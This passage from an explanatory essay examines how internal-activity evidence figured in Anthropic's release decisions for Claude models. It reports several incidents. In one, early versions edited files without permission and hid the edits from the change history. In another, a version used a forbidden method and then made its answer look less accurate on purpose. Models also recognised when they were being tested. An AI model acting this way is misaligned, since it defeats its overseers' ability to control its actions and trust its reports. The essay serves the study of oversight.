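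A lender's model that inferred nationality from writing style might treat foreign applicants differently even when their applications don't mention it. Validators who saw such an inference would have a reason to test the model on pairs of applications that differ only in writing style.

A second investigation changed the researchers' view of why a fault occurred. A software tool returned 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Internal activity associated with deception made the researchers suspect that the model had misreported the result on purpose. They then traced which parts of the model had influenced the answer and found that it had already calculated 491 while reading the question, and that this calculation outweighed the tool's result. A developer who accepted the first explanation might have tried to train the model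 to be more honest, when the more urgent problem was that it confused two sources of information. But the deception-related activity continued after the wrong report, and Anthropic concludes that the model then recognised its answer as misleading.

In a third case, Anthropic saw a warning sign but made no targeted change. Researchers asked an early version of the model a question about animal welfare, in a format copied from a published experiment on AI deception. The model sometimes referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in that experiment, although the question contained none. It always decided not to follow them. This behaviour became much rarer in the final model. However, the activation oracle still mentioned Jones Foods even when the model's answer was normal. Leaving the association alone was reasonable if it has no effect, but a test of the answers alone would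 have suggested that it was gone.

### What release decisions depended on

Anthropic based its decision about the safety standard for Opus 4.6 mainly on what the model could do. Specialist teams tested the model's abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and another team criticised their reports. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy then decided. The tests were no longer conclusive for the threshold on automated AI research, so Anthropic relied mostly on impressions of the model's work and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher.

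Evidence from the model's internal activity contributed to a separate assessment of whether the model had harmful tendencies. That assessment found more misbehaviour than before in a few areas, but none that "rose to levels that affected our deployment assessment". Studying the internal activity helped researchers understand particular faults, but according to Anthropic, the release decision rested mainly on capability tests and people's judgement.

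The clearest restriction came in April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to only a small number of partners. Anthropic said it did this because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This finding was about the model's behaviour and did not require probing its internals.

Internal evidence had a more formal role in an earlier decision about the same model. Before letting staff use it widely in software that could act on the company's own systems, Anthropic held a 24-hour review. Specialists in alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security carried out about a dozen assessments. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February. The case therefore can't show whether a worrying internal finding would have been enough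 to prevent that use.

*Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the system card, reports that the review also missed serious problems. In one incident, an early version found a way to edit files without permission, then kept the edits out of the change history. In another, it got an answer by a forbidden method and reasoned that its final answer should not look too accurate. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them.

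Researchers found patterns associated with concealment and manipulation in the internal activity during these incidents, even where the reasoning text was ambiguous. Anthropic concludes that the early versions were aware of deceiving people. That conclusion calls for some caution, because similar patterns appeared in the case of the calculation that returned 492, which began as a mix-up. The finding still gave developers a reason not to dismiss the incidents as clumsy mistakes.

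Anthropic changed the model's training several times with these behaviours in mind. Its monitoring had found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, and it found none from the final version. The comparison is encouraging, but the versions differed in many ways, and such rare behaviour can be absent from a sample by chance. Anthropic was also responding to behaviour that people and monitoring software had noticed before internal evidence helped to explain it.

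### Checking whether a model suspects a test

Internal evidence may be most useful for judging how far to trust behavioural tests, because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it than in real use. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6, the model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of conversations, compared with about 11% for two earlier models. But when the institute showed it one real conversation and one simulated one and asked which was the test, it was right 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model.

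The model's failure to mention a test was therefore poor evidence that it did not suspect one. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked at internal activity instead. In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, it found signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested. Anthropic judged this low enough to keep relying on the tests, together with other evidence. It did not explain in that judgement why 29% is low enough when, say, 50% might not be.

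A developer can also suppress the internal activity associated with a model's suspicion that it is being tested, then rerun the test, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. If the model behaves worse with that activity suppressed, the ordinary results overstated how well it behaves. An explanation tool can therefore change a release decision by changing how much weight people give to behavioral test results.

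Developers sometimes release a model despite doubts about its tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. It saw no extreme misbehaviour, but the model's outputs mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Reliable experiments would have taken much longer. Anthropic published Apollo's statement and released the model in February, relying on its own assessment and on the institute's three working days of testing.

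Later announcements also emphasise behaviour. When Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it cited an automated assessment that found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. The system card's alignment summary also compares how the models behaved in tests. These examples all come from one developer, so they are weak evidence about how others decide. Anthropic's published reasons for releasing or restricting a model are mostly about what the model did in tests, with evidence about its internal workings used as support.

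### Why success stories are weak evidence

People tend to publish successes. Suppose 40 factories each replace a machine because of an attribution list that is no better than a guess. Yields go up and down anyway, so over the next two months they rise in 20 factories and fall in 20. If only ten factories publish their results, all with rising yields, readers will find ten successes and no failures. Hitachi ABB's experiment is convincing because it compared wafers from the same batch. The before-and-after figures from its second product, and those from the IBM toolkit's developers, could both have come from a list that was no better than a guess.

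Companies also write many of these accounts themselves or control what others can see. Hitachi ABB calculated the 21.7% from yields that it kept secret. IBM's developers had an interest in showing that their toolkit was useful. Anthropic published several findings that embarrassed it, which makes its account more believable, but its staff chose which cases to investigate and describe. A bank that discovered the payslip fault would have even less reason to publish it, because every applicant it had wrongly refused might complain.

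Independent research doesn't supply the missing evidence. Only about 20% of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed had an author from industry. The review also excluded case studies that did not collect evidence from people, so it would have left out an experiment on wafers.

Hitachi ABB showed that its chosen machines were better, and the researchers showed that some simpler methods would have missed one of them. But they didn't have a second team of engineers study the same records for the same two months without SHAP scores. Such a team might have noticed the scratches under a microscope.

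A company could learn more from its own cases by recording every investigation that an explanation prompts, including those that find nothing. For example, if a bank's validators investigate 50 suspicious inputs in a year, take three days on each and find 5 real faults, they have worked 150 days, or 30 days per fault. The bank can then compare that with the time it takes to find a fault through customer complaints, loan officers' overrides and ordinary testing, and decide how to divide its validators' time.
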